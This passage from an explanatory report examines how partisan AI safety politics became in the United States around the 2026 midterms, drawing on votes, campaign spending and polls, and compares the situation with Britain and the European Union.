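Congress has held few votes on AI that researchers could use to measure partisanship. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and Congress had still passed no law regulating AI by the 2026 midterms. Trump relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026 he signed an order asking developers to submit models for security review, and that autumn several companies agreed to safety principles that included independent audits but set no penalty for companies that ignored the principles.

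Party differences are clearer in policy proposals. Progressives lead the campaign for a ban on superintelligence, while several milder bills have both Democratic and Republican sponsors. Politicians therefore disagree more about how strictly to regulate AI than about whether to regulate it. Republican leaders also differ more from their own voters than Democratic leaders do. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Republicans thought Trump's administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough.

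The midterms may widen this divide even if AI money decided very few races. Public First wanted allies in both parties, but most of the candidates it backed who won competitive seats in Congress are Democrats. William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement who had called for a pause on AI models and data centres, won Michigan's 7th district, where Tomorrow Together had opposed the Republican Tom Barrett. Republicans who might have sponsored safety bills lost, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

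Democrats also have a new reason to claim the issue. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger over data centres helped them win. Whether or not that is right, politicians who believe it will campaign on AI again in 2028. Leading the Future also intends to be active in that election and has more than $20 million left over.

### How the public sees the movement

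Hardly anyone has polled Americans about AI safety campaigners, so the best evidence on their image is indirect. The annual Axios Harris poll measures the reputations of well-known companies among Americans. In 2024, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the gap was 12 points, according to The Washington Times (2026). The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also grew in the same direction.

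Anthropic's partisan gap was only one point. It is the AI company most closely associated with safety, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products earlier that year. If the public already thought of AI safety as left-wing, Anthropic should have been much more popular with Democrats than with Republicans. The result is weak evidence that the public did not see AI safety that way, because many people may know Anthropic only as the maker of a chatbot. The poll also came out in May, before Coxon's resignation and the administration's September attacks on effective altruism.

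A right-wing campaign against AI companies would have an audience. Republicans trust businesses to use AI responsibly more than other Americans do, but Gallup found that their trust fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, the largest drop of any political group.

The movement's partisan image seems strongest among people who follow politics for a living. Trump's officials and the industry's allies describe AI safety as a left-wing project, and the populist super PACs are trying to link the Democrats with opposition to the industry. Voters have not yet absorbed either message, but both sides have money and two years until the next presidential election.

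### Britain and the European Union

British parties are not comparably divided over AI safety. A Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the AI Safety Summit in 2023. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill to create them by the end of 2025. Members of several parties have signed ControlAI's statement on extinction risk. The main dispute is between campaigners who want a law and governments of either party that want investment.

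The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with support from the main groups on the left and right. The act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that could pose systemic risks. A left-right argument became more visible in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed delaying some of the act's other rules and Socialist and Green members objected. The two sides argued mostly about business costs and citizens' rights, and little about extinction.

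Campaigners who present the European Union's AI Act to Congress as a model could appeal much more to Democrats than to Republicans. Pew's March 2025 survey found that 54% of Democrats trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, while 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and a third trusted the EU.
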